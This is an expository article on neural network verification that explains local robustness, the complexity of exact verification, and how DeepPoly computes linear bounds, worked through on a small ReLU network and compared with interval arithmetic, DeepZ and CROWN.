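# DeepPoly, mixed-integer programming and the ERAN benchmark in neural network verification

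## What a neural network verifier is asked and what it can answer

Neural network verification uses algorithms to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given region, or to find an input on which it misbehaves. It adapts formal verification, long established for ordinary software, to programs that are trained rather than written by hand. Researchers are interested in it partly because image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters a picture very slightly, and partly because of plans to use networks where mistakes are dangerous. In *Reluplex*, for example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

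Verifiers trade speed against the certainty of reaching an answer, and DeepPoly and mixed-integer programming are at opposite ends of that trade-off. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which passes quickly computed linear bounds through the network layer by layer and sometimes cannot decide. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated the network exactly into a mixed-integer program (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). A general-purpose solver can then decide every case, given enough time. Many later comparisons between verifiers use ERAN, an analyser from ETH Zurich published with a collection of trained networks. Verifiers also compete annually in VNN-COMP, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th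 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still give its goal as an objective comparison of scalability and speed.

### Networks and local robustness

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, and then applies an activation function to every entry separately. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the step from layer $i-1$ to layer $i$ as

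$$\hat z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad z^{(i)} = \sigma(\hat z^{(i)}),$$

where $z^{(0)}$ is the input. The entries of $\hat z^{(i)}$ are the pre-activation values. In a ReLU network the activation function is $\max(0, x)$, so a neuron with a positive pre-activation value passes it on unchanged (the neuron is active) and a neuron with a negative one outputs 0 (it is inactive). The final layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

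Local robustness is the property that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same class. The distance is usually a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to each input value. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, pixel $i$ may then lie anywhere between $x_i - \epsilon$ and $x_i + \epsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1, and all the pixels together range over a box. If $f_j$ is the score of class $j$ and the original image belongs to class $k$, robustness requires

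$$f_k(x') - f_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the box and every } j \neq k.$$

With ten digit classes, this makes nine inequalities, each about the difference between two scores. This matters because one score can exceed another at every input even when their ranges overlap.

The guarantee covers only one box around one input. Other useful properties also pair a box of inputs with linear inequalities on the outputs. One ACAS Xu property that Katz and colleagues tested assumes that an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Under those conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

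Testing can refute such a property but cannot prove it. Singh and colleagues calculate that if a perturbation allows just two values for each of the 784 pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the box already holds $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$. The real box is a continuum. Testing only the extreme values would not be enough even if it were feasible, because the worst input may lie in the interior. For example, the network $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ outputs 1 at both ends of $[-1, 1]$ and 0 in the middle, so testing only the ends would not refute the false claim that the output is always at least 0.5.

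Attack algorithms search the box more effectively, typically by following gradients, and often find a misclassified input. Failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues point to defences that seemed successful when published but later proved vulnerable to a new class of attacks.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier reasons about the whole box at once, and a run can end in four ways:

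- **Proved:** every input in the box satisfies the property.
- **Counterexample found:** the verifier returns a concrete input in the box that violates the property.
- **Unknown:** the method finished its work and could not decide.
- **Timeout:** the run reached its time limit without a verdict.

Tools built on solvers search for a violation, so they often word the first two answers the other way round. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if no violating input exists. Tjeng and colleagues likewise define a network as robust around an input exactly when the constraints describing a misclassified neighbour are infeasible (no point satisfies them).

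A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything has it. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property is true. (Usage varies a little. Katz and colleagues count a wrong claim of a violation as unsoundness too, although anyone can catch that error by running the network on the alleged counterexample.)

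An incomplete verifier simplifies the problem by using a relaxation, a larger set that is easier to analyze and contains every value the network can take. If every point in this set satisfies the property, so does the network. If some point violates it, the network may never produce that point, so the verifier cannot determine whether the network violates the property.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every query only if it has unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues, who normally stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds on an input, observe that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries. The user can still resolve more of them by waiting longer, whereas a method that computes quick bounds in a single pass gives the same "unknown" however much time is left.

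### Why exact answers can take so long

The search for a counterexample can be posed as a yes-or-no problem of whether the box contains an input whose output violates the property. Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) accepted the claim but found and repaired flaws in the proof. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

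Sälzer and Lange use a certificate that lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive. They object to the more natural certificate, the counterexample itself, on the grounds that nobody had shown how many digits such an input might need. Once the list is fixed, every ReLU turns into linear constraints (output equal to input and input at least 0, or output 0 and input at most 0), leaving a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has $2^n$ possible lists, so a verifier that tries them all solves up to $2^n$ linear programs.

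To show that the problem is also as hard as anything in NP, both proofs turn a logical formula into a network. They start from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of three terms holds. The network's inputs stand for the variables, small groups of neurons compute "or" and "not", and the output reaches its target only if all clauses hold. The delicate step is to force real-valued inputs to be 0 or 1. The original gadget of Katz and colleagues let values such as 0.5 through, an error they also fixed in a later version. Sälzer and Lange use

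$$\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is 0 exactly when $x$ is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange prove hardness even for networks with a single layer and one output. Their networks may contain neurons without an activation function, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) removes the need for these by writing each one as the difference of two ReLUs. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that this holds for networks with two layers and one output on any input region that contains an open set, so the hardness does not come from an unusually shaped region.

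If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone assumes, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on all ReLU networks. Any sound verifier that does run in polynomial time, such as DeepPoly, must therefore leave some true properties unproved, though the theorem does not establish how often this happens.

Researchers have looked for conditions that would make the problem easier, but recent results are mostly discouraging. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with $\ell$ layers, at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs. Such a network has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions, and under a standard assumption about 3SAT, no algorithm does essentially better in general than checking them one by one. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*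 (Soltanalian, 2026), a technical report, considers networks with small random errors added to every weight. It shows, under a similar assumption, that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network. These results assume exact arithmetic. For networks that run in fixed- or floating-point numbers, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that one version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still.

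These results concern the worst network an adversary could build. Soltanalian says that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and experience suggests that many are not. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks because the search could ignore most of the ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

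Much of that success depends on pre-activation bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ on the value that enters a neuron's ReLU. A neuron is active everywhere in the box if $l \geq 0$ and inactive everywhere if $u \leq 0$, so in both cases it needs no case split. Only unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$, need one. The number of cases can therefore grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, which tighter bounds can reduce.

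### A network small enough to check by hand

Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in $[-1, 1]$. One can think of them as the two pixels of a very small image. The network computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_3 &= x_1 + x_2, & x_4 &= x_1 - x_2,\\
x_5 &= \max(0, x_3), & x_6 &= \max(0, x_4),\\
x_7 &= x_5 + x_6, & x_8 &= x_5 - x_6,\\
x_9 &= \max(0, x_7), & x_{10} &= \max(0, x_8),\\
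x_{11} &= x_9 + x_{10} + 1, & x_{12} &= x_{10}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The outputs $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$ are the scores of two classes. Singh and colleagues ask whether $x_{11}$ is greater than $x_{12}$ for every input in this box, which is local robustness. A second question, whether $x_7$ is always at most 2.5, distinguishes the methods better.

The second question depends on only two ReLUs, so four sign cases settle it:

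- If $x_3 \geq 0$ and $x_4 \geq 0$, then $x_7 = x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$, which is at most 2.
- If $x_3 \geq 0$ and $x_4 \leq 0$, then $x_7 = x_3 = x_1 + x_2$, again at most 2.
- If $x_3 \leq 0$ and $x_4 \geq 0$, then $x_7 = x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, at most 2.
- If both are at most 0, then $x_7 = 0$.

The input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ gives $x_7 = 2$, so the true maximum is 2 and the answer is yes. The answer to the first question is also yes. Since $x_7$ is never negative, $x_9 = x_7$, so $x_{11} - x_{12} = x_7 + 1$, which lies between 1 and 3.

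Interval arithmetic, the sound method that needs the least computation, does much worse. It passes only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from one layer to the next.

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, $x_4$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$, $x_9$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_8$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_{10}$, $x_{12}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
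| $x_{11}$ | $[1, 7]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
| $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $[-1, 7]$ | $[1, 3]$ |

The bounds do show that the ReLU on $x_7$ is always active, which leaves three unstable neurons, those fed by $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_8$. But $x_7$ can reach its upper limit of 4 only if $x_5 = 2$ and $x_6 = 2$ together, which is impossible because $x_5 = 2$ only at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_6 = 2$ only at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same two inputs. It also treats the $x_{10}$ in $x_{11}$ and the $x_{10}$ in $x_{12}$ as if they could differ. Even the exact ranges of the two outputs overlap, so comparing separate ranges cannot prove robustness here, however tight they are.

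With these bounds, a verifier must return "unknown" for both properties, although both are true. DeepPoly keeps enough of the relations that these bounds lose to prove the first property. It also lowers the upper bound on $x_7$ to 3, which is still too high to prove the second. An exact encoding finds the true maximum of 2, which proves it.

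## How DeepPoly computes its bounds

Interval arithmetic cannot prove either property of the small network because it does not track how the neurons depend on one another. DeepPoly tracks some of these dependencies by storing linear bounds on each neuron in terms of earlier neurons. To compute a numerical bound, it substitutes these linear bounds backward through the network until only the inputs remain.

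DeepPoly is a form of abstract interpretation, a long-established way of analysing programs. An abstract interpreter runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs rather than a single input. Each description is called an abstract element, and the kinds of description allowed make up the abstract domain. Every operation in the program needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a description of the values before the operation into one of the values after it. The rule is sound if the new description covers everything the operation can produce from the values covered by the old one. Like any relaxation, the new description may also cover values that never occur. For ordinary programs, the interpreter may have to repeat a loop until the description stops changing. A feedforward network has no loops, so one pass from inputs to outputs is enough. Interval arithmetic is also a form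 of abstract interpretation, with boxes as its abstract elements.

### What DeepPoly stores for each neuron

Singh and colleagues treat the affine step and the activation function as separate assignments, which is why the small network has eight neurons but twelve variables. For each variable $x_i$, DeepPoly's abstract element holds two linear expressions and two numbers:

$$a_i^{\le}(x) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; a_i^{\ge}(x), \qquad l_i \le x_i \le u_i.$$

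The expressions $a_i^{\le}$ and $a_i^{\ge}$ may contain a constant and any variables that come before $x_i$, but none that come after it. (Later papers, such as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), write them as $L$ and $U$.)

A network with $n$ variables therefore has exactly $2n$ linear constraints. The general-purpose Polyhedra domain allows any number of constraints between any variables, and that number can grow exponentially, which makes the domain impractical for networks with thousands of neurons. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), DeepPoly is faster than Polyhedra and, on neural networks, more precise than simpler domains such as Octagons, Zones and Zonotopes.

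An invariant ties the numbers to the expressions. Every point that satisfies all the linear bounds must also satisfy all the numerical ones:

$$\{x : a_i^{\le}(x) \le x_i \le a_i^{\ge}(x) \text{ for all } i\} \;\subseteq\; [l_1,u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n,u_n].$$

Thanks to the invariant, a transformer can look up the range of a variable instead of solving an optimisation problem to find it.

### The ReLU rule

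Suppose $x_j = \max(0, x_i)$, and write $l$ and $u$ for the stored bounds on $x_i$. There are three cases:

- If $u \le 0$, the neuron is inactive. Both linear bounds on $x_j$ are 0, and so are both numbers.
- If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active. Both linear bounds are $x_i$, and $x_j$ takes over the numbers $l$ and $u$.
- If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and DeepPoly uses

$$\lambda x_i \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x_i - l)}{u - l}, \qquad l_j = \lambda l, \quad u_j = u,$$

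with $\lambda$ equal to 0 or 1.

Only the unstable case loses information. There, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the graph stays below that line because it bends upwards. The lower line, $\lambda x_i$, would be valid for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, since $\lambda x_i$ is at most 0 when $x_i$ is negative and at most $x_i$ when $x_i$ is positive.

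To choose $\lambda$, DeepPoly compares the areas between the two lines. The vertical gap between them is $-\lambda l$ at the left end and $(1-\lambda)u$ at the right end, so they enclose a trapezoid of area

$$A(\lambda) = \tfrac12 (u - l)\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,u - \lambda\, l\bigr].$$

This is linear in $\lambda$, so no intermediate slope can beat both extremes. They give

$$A(0) = \tfrac12\, u\,(u-l), \qquad A(1) = \tfrac12\,(-l)(u-l).$$

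DeepPoly therefore takes $\lambda = 0$ if $u \le -l$ and $\lambda = 1$ otherwise. For example, with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the area is 6 for $\lambda = 0$ and 2 for $\lambda = 1$, so the lower bound is $x_i \le x_j$.

In the first layer, if the box is centred on the original input, $l$ and $u$ are equally far from the neuron's value at that input, so $\lambda = 1$ exactly when the neuron is active there. The rule is only a heuristic, because a smaller area allows fewer impossible values at one neuron but does not guarantee a tighter bound at the output.

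In the unstable case with $\lambda = 1$, DeepPoly stores the numerical lower bound $l_j = l$, which is negative even though a ReLU's output never is. A lower bound of 0 would be correct for the network, but the constraint $x_i \le x_j$ still permits negative values of $x_j$, so storing 0 would break the invariant that every permitted point lies between the stored bounds. The transformers' soundness proofs rely on this invariant. For example, an upper line drawn from $l$ to $u$ drops below the ReLU's graph to the left of $l$, so it would not be a valid upper bound if inputs below $l$ were permitted.

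### Why DeepPoly keeps only one lower line

DeepPoly keeps only one of the lower bounds $0 \le x_j$ and $x_i \le x_j$, although both are true. Keeping both would give the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. Its area is $-lu/2$, which is 1.5 in the example with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, compared with 2 for DeepPoly's region.

The trouble starts when a later neuron adds several ReLU outputs together. In the small network, $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$. If $x_5$ had the lower bounds 0 and $x_3$, and $x_6$ had the lower bounds 0 and $x_4$, substitution would produce four lower bounds on $x_7$:

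$$0, \qquad x_3, \qquad x_4, \qquad x_3 + x_4.$$

In general, a neuron with $p$ positive coefficients on unstable neurons would get $2^p$ lower bounds. With $q$ negative coefficients on unstable neurons, it would also get $2^q$ upper bounds, because an upper bound uses the lower bounds of the neurons with negative coefficients. A neuron with 100 positive coefficients on unstable neurons would have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ lower bounds, and the next layer would combine these again. With one lower line per neuron, each substitution turns an expression into only one new expression.

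### Affine layers and back-substitution

For an affine assignment $x_i = v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, DeepPoly sets both linear bounds to the right-hand side. This step is exact, and it covers convolutional layers because a convolution is an affine map. The harder step is finding $l_i$ and $u_i$.

The obvious shortcut is to insert the stored numbers for each $x_j$, which is what interval arithmetic does. DeepPoly inserts linear bounds instead, then the linear bounds of the variables that appear in those, and so on until only a constant remains. To compute a lower bound, it starts from $a_i^{\le}$. Suppose that after some steps the expression is $v' + \sum_j w'_j x_j$. The next expression is

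$$v' + \sum_j \Bigl( \max(0, w'_j)\, a_j^{\le}(x) + \min(w'_j, 0)\, a_j^{\ge}(x) \Bigr).$$

In each term, one of the two factors $\max(0, w'_j)$ and $\min(w'_j, 0)$ is zero, so the sign of the coefficient determines which bound to use. For a lower limit on the sum, DeepPoly uses the variable's lower bound if the coefficient is positive, since the term is smallest when the variable is smallest, and the upper bound if the coefficient is negative, since the term is then smallest when the variable is largest. For $u_i$, it uses the opposite bound in each case.

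Each replacement can only lower the expression (or raise it, when computing $u_i$), so every intermediate expression is a valid bound. The process stops because each step removes the latest remaining variable and introduces only earlier ones.

The linear bounds of an input are simply the ends of its interval, so the last step picks the worst end for each input separately. For a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$, and an expression $c \cdot x + d$ in the inputs, this gives

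$$\min_x\,(c \cdot x + d) = c \cdot x_0 - \epsilon \sum_i |c_i| + d.$$

Only the sum changes when the distance between inputs is measured differently. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which uses DeepPoly on networks for data transmission, replaces the sum with another norm of $c$ to handle round regions as well as boxes.

### The small network from start to finish

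Both inputs of the small network lie in $[-1, 1]$. The first affine step gives $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, each between $-2$ and 2. Both are unstable, with $u = -l$, so the two areas are equal (4 each) and DeepPoly takes $\lambda = 0$:

$$0 \le x_5 \le \tfrac12 x_3 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le \tfrac12 x_4 + 1.$$

In $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound uses the two upper lines:

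$$x_7 \;\le\; \tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac12 x_4 + 2 \;=\; \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The input $x_2$ cancels, so the upper bound falls below the 4 that interval arithmetic gives. The two lower lines give the lower bound $x_7 \ge 0$.

For $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ the signs differ. The upper bound combines the upper line of $x_5$ with the lower line of $x_6$, so

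$$x_8 \;\le\; \tfrac12 x_3 + 1 - 0 \;=\; \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 2,$$

and the lower bound is $-2$ by the mirror-image calculation. Because $x_7$ is never negative, its ReLU is exact and $x_9 = x_7$. The ReLU on $x_8$ is unstable and has the same bounds as the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues arrive at the following values:

| Variable | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound | Range |
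|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5$ | $0$ | $0.5x_3 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $0$ | $0.5x_4 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $[0, 3]$ |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | $[0, 3]$ |
| $x_{10}$ | $0$ | $0.5x_8 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $[1, 5.5]$ |
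| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $x_{10}$ | $[0, 2]$ |

The upper bound on $x_{11}$ shows a longer chain of substitutions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1 &\le x_7 + \tfrac12 x_8 + 2\\
&= \tfrac32 x_5 + \tfrac12 x_6 + 2\\
&\le \tfrac34 x_3 + \tfrac14 x_4 + 4\\
&= x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 5.5.
\end{aligned}
$$

The true maximum is 5.

For the first question, whether $x_{11}$ always exceeds $x_{12}$, subtracting the separate ranges still gives a lower limit of only $-1$. DeepPoly instead adds a new variable for the difference and bounds it like any other affine assignment:

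$$x_{13} = x_{11} - x_{12} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1.$$

The two copies of $x_{10}$ cancel before DeepPoly has to use a loose bound on either. Further substitution gives $0 + 1 \le x_{13} \le x_1 + 3$, so $x_{13}$ lies in $[1, 4]$. The lower limit is positive, which proves the property. With more than two classes, DeepPoly adds one such difference for each rival class.

DeepPoly cannot answer the second question, whether $x_7$ is always at most 2.5, because its upper bound on $x_7$ is 3. The bound reaches 3 wherever $x_1 = 1$. For example, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the upper lines allow $x_5$ and $x_6$ to be 1.5 each, but the network computes 1 for both.

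### Sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

The same scheme works for other activation functions, provided someone supplies a line below the function and a line above it. Sigmoid and tanh are both S-shaped: they rise everywhere, bending upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. Let $g$ be either function, and let

$$\lambda = \frac{g(u) - g(l)}{u - l}, \qquad \lambda' = \min\bigl(g'(l),\, g'(u)\bigr).$$

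The slope $\lambda$ is that of the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, and $\lambda'$ is the curve's smallest slope between $l$ and $u$. DeepPoly's lower line starts at the left end, $(l, g(l))$. If $l > 0$, it has slope $\lambda$, because the curve bends downwards and so lies above the line joining its ends. Otherwise it has slope $\lambda'$, and the curve stays above it because the curve's slope is never less than $\lambda'$. The upper line passes through the right end, $(u, g(u))$, with slope $\lambda$ if $u \le 0$ and slope $\lambda'$ otherwise. The numerical bounds are $g(l)$ and $g(u)$. If $l = u$, the output is a constant.

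For tanh on $[-1, 1]$, both bounding lines have slope 0.42. At 0, where tanh is 0, the lower line is at about $-0.34$ and the upper line at about 0.34. Sigmoid and tanh have no straight segments, so DeepPoly loses some precision at every sigmoid or tanh neuron with $l < u$, but it loses none at a stable ReLU.

A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of several inputs. If one input's lower limit exceeds the upper limits of all the others, the output always equals that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower limit as the lower linear bound and the largest upper limit as a constant upper bound. For example, with two inputs in $[0, 3]$ and $[1, 2]$, the output is at least the second input and at most 3. Because the upper bound is a constant, it keeps no relation to earlier neurons, so their terms cannot cancel through it during back-substitution.

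### Cost and ways to reduce it

In a network with $L$ layers of at most $n$ neurons each, an expression has at most $n$ coefficients during back-substitution, and passing it back through one affine layer multiplies them by a matrix with up to $n^2$ entries. Bounding one neuron therefore takes on the order of $n^2 L$ operations, roughly as many as running the whole network once on an ordinary input. The ReLU rule adds a constant amount of work per neuron, because $l$ and $u$ are already stored.

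The analysis bounds up to $nL$ neurons, so it takes on the order of $n^3 L^2$ operations in total. For six layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 6 million operations per neuron and at most 36 billion overall. The work parallelizes well because neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other's bounds.

Linear programming can give tighter bounds than DeepPoly, but it takes more computation. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, describes how to get the best possible bounds from relaxing each ReLU separately. A solver minimises and maximises every neuron in turn, which takes two linear programs per neuron, and a network may have millions of neurons. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents back-substitution as a greedy substitute for these linear programs, but back-substitution is still the main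 bottleneck of DeepPoly's analysis.

The user can further reduce the computation by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the stored numeric bounds there, or by doing the full substitution for only some neurons. Stopping early can loosen the bounds. For $x_7$, stopping at $x_5$ and $x_6$ gives an upper bound of $2 + 2 = 4$. Going back one more layer also gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + 2 = 4$. The bound drops to 3 only when the substitution reaches the inputs, because $x_2$ cancels there.

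Whether a shortcut affects the result depends on the property, however. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) describes a variant called CROWN-IBP that uses interval arithmetic for all intermediate neurons and back-substitution only for the outputs. On the small network, with DeepPoly's ReLU lines, this shortcut would put $x_7$ in $[0, 4]$ instead of $[0, 3]$. These bounds still show that its ReLU is active, and the final substitution again yields $[1, 4]$ for $x_{11} - x_{12}$.

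*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) saves time and memory differently, by summarising a block of layers so that back-substitution can jump over it. In its example, which uses the same small network, the jump makes the range of $x_{11}$ wider than the $[1, 5.5]$ that layer-by-layer substitution gives. Since every partly substituted expression is a valid bound, a verifier can tighten its bounds with little extra computation by evaluating each expression along the way and keeping the best result, as *BernBRS* (2026) does.

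### How DeepZ differs

DeepZ came from the same group shortly before DeepPoly, in Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). It is also an abstract interpreter, but it writes each neuron as an equation instead of a pair of bounds:

$$\hat x = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha_p \varepsilon_p, \qquad \varepsilon_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The $\varepsilon_i$ are noise symbols, unknowns that may take any value between $-1$ and 1. DeepZ records that two neurons depend on the same input by sharing noise symbols between them. The set of values that all neurons can take together under these equations is a zonotope.

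Affine layers are exact and need no back-substitution, because DeepZ only has to add and scale the coefficients on the way forward. For an unstable ReLU, it encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope $s = u/(u-l)$ and introduces one new noise symbol to cover the gap:

$$\hat x_j = s\,\hat x_i + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

DeepZ's upper line is the same as DeepPoly's, and its lower line is $s x_i$, whose slope $s$ is always strictly between 0 and 1. A larger perturbation radius makes more neurons unstable, which adds noise symbols and increases DeepZ's running time.

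DeepZ's parallelogram has area $-ul$. DeepPoly's region is smaller unless $u = -l$, when the areas are equal. With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, DeepZ's area is 3 and DeepPoly's is 2. But neither region contains the other, so DeepZ sometimes gives the better bound. For example, to bound $\max(0, x) - 0.75x$ from below with $x$ in $[-1, 3]$, DeepZ replaces $\max(0, x)$ with its lower line $0.75x$, which cancels the second term and gives the exact minimum of 0. DeepPoly's lower line is $x$, which leaves $0.25x$ and gives a lower bound of $-0.25$.

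On the small network DeepPoly does better. DeepZ computes

$$x_7 = 1 + x_1 + \tfrac12 \varepsilon_5 + \tfrac12 \varepsilon_6,$$

which lies in $[-1, 3]$. The upper limit is DeepPoly's 3, but the lower limit is now negative, so DeepZ has to treat the ReLU on $x_7$ as unstable and lose precision there as well. It ends with $x_{11} - x_{12}$ in $[0.25, 4]$. That still proves the first property, with a quarter of DeepPoly's margin, and leaves the second unknown.

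DeepPoly is usually tighter in practice. Jovanović and colleagues scored each method's tightness by how much it proves across a range of radii on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. Interval arithmetic scored 0.73, DeepZ 3.00 and DeepPoly 3.36. They add that for most pairs of methods, such an ordering is observed in experiments rather than proved.

### Why CROWN computes the same bounds

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which they developed separately from DeepPoly. They started from Fast-Lin rather than from abstract interpretation. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and has the same precision as DeepZ on ReLU networks. CROWN lets the slopes of the two lines differ.

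Its central theorem gives every output an explicit linear lower and upper bound in terms of the inputs. To derive the lower bound, CROWN starts with a row $c$ of coefficients on the outputs of layer $k$ and moves back one layer by computing

$$c' = (c \odot \omega)\, W^{(k)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $W^{(k)}$ is the layer's weight matrix. The entry $\omega_i$ is the slope of neuron $i$'s lower line if $c_i \ge 0$ and the slope of its upper line if $c_i < 0$. The constants follow the same rule. This is DeepPoly's back-substitution, written for a whole layer at once.

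Like DeepPoly, CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU above by the line $u(x-l)/(u-l)$ and below by a line of slope 0 or 1, choosing the slope that gives the smaller area. Both methods compute the same $l$ and $u$ for the first layer, so they draw the same lines there and get the same $l$ and $u$ for the second layer, and so on to the output. Jovanović and colleagues therefore treat CROWN and DeepPoly as one relaxation.

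The equivalence has a small exception. If $u = -l$, both areas are equal, and CROWN takes slope 1 where DeepPoly takes slope 0. In the small network, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are exactly such ties. With CROWN's choice the lower bound on $x_7$ becomes

$$x_7 \;\ge\; x_3 + x_4 \;=\; 2x_1 \;\ge\; -2$$

instead of 0. The ReLU on $x_7$ is now unstable, with lower line $x_9 \ge x_7$, and the lower limit on $x_{11} - x_{12}$ falls to $-1$. CROWN as published would therefore fail to prove the property that DeepPoly proves. Keeping the best partial bound would repair this, since $x_5$ and $x_6$ are ReLU outputs and cannot be negative.

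The small network has these ties because its first layer has no constants and its box is centred on 0. Ties should be very rare in a trained network. The example matters more as a warning that two slopes can tie under the area rule even when the proof succeeds with only one of them.

Choosing the slope well does increase the provable radius on average. Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which the lower slope is fixed at $u/(u-l)$, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that choice. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that the average radius they could prove rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, or 26%. They had to find each radius by binary search, repeating the whole computation for each value of $\epsilon$ because the lines change with $\epsilon$.

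For sigmoid and tanh, CROWN and DeepPoly are related but not equivalent. When a neuron's range includes 0, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point further right, which CROWN finds by binary search. DeepPoly's upper line passes through the right end with slope $\lambda'$, which needs no search.

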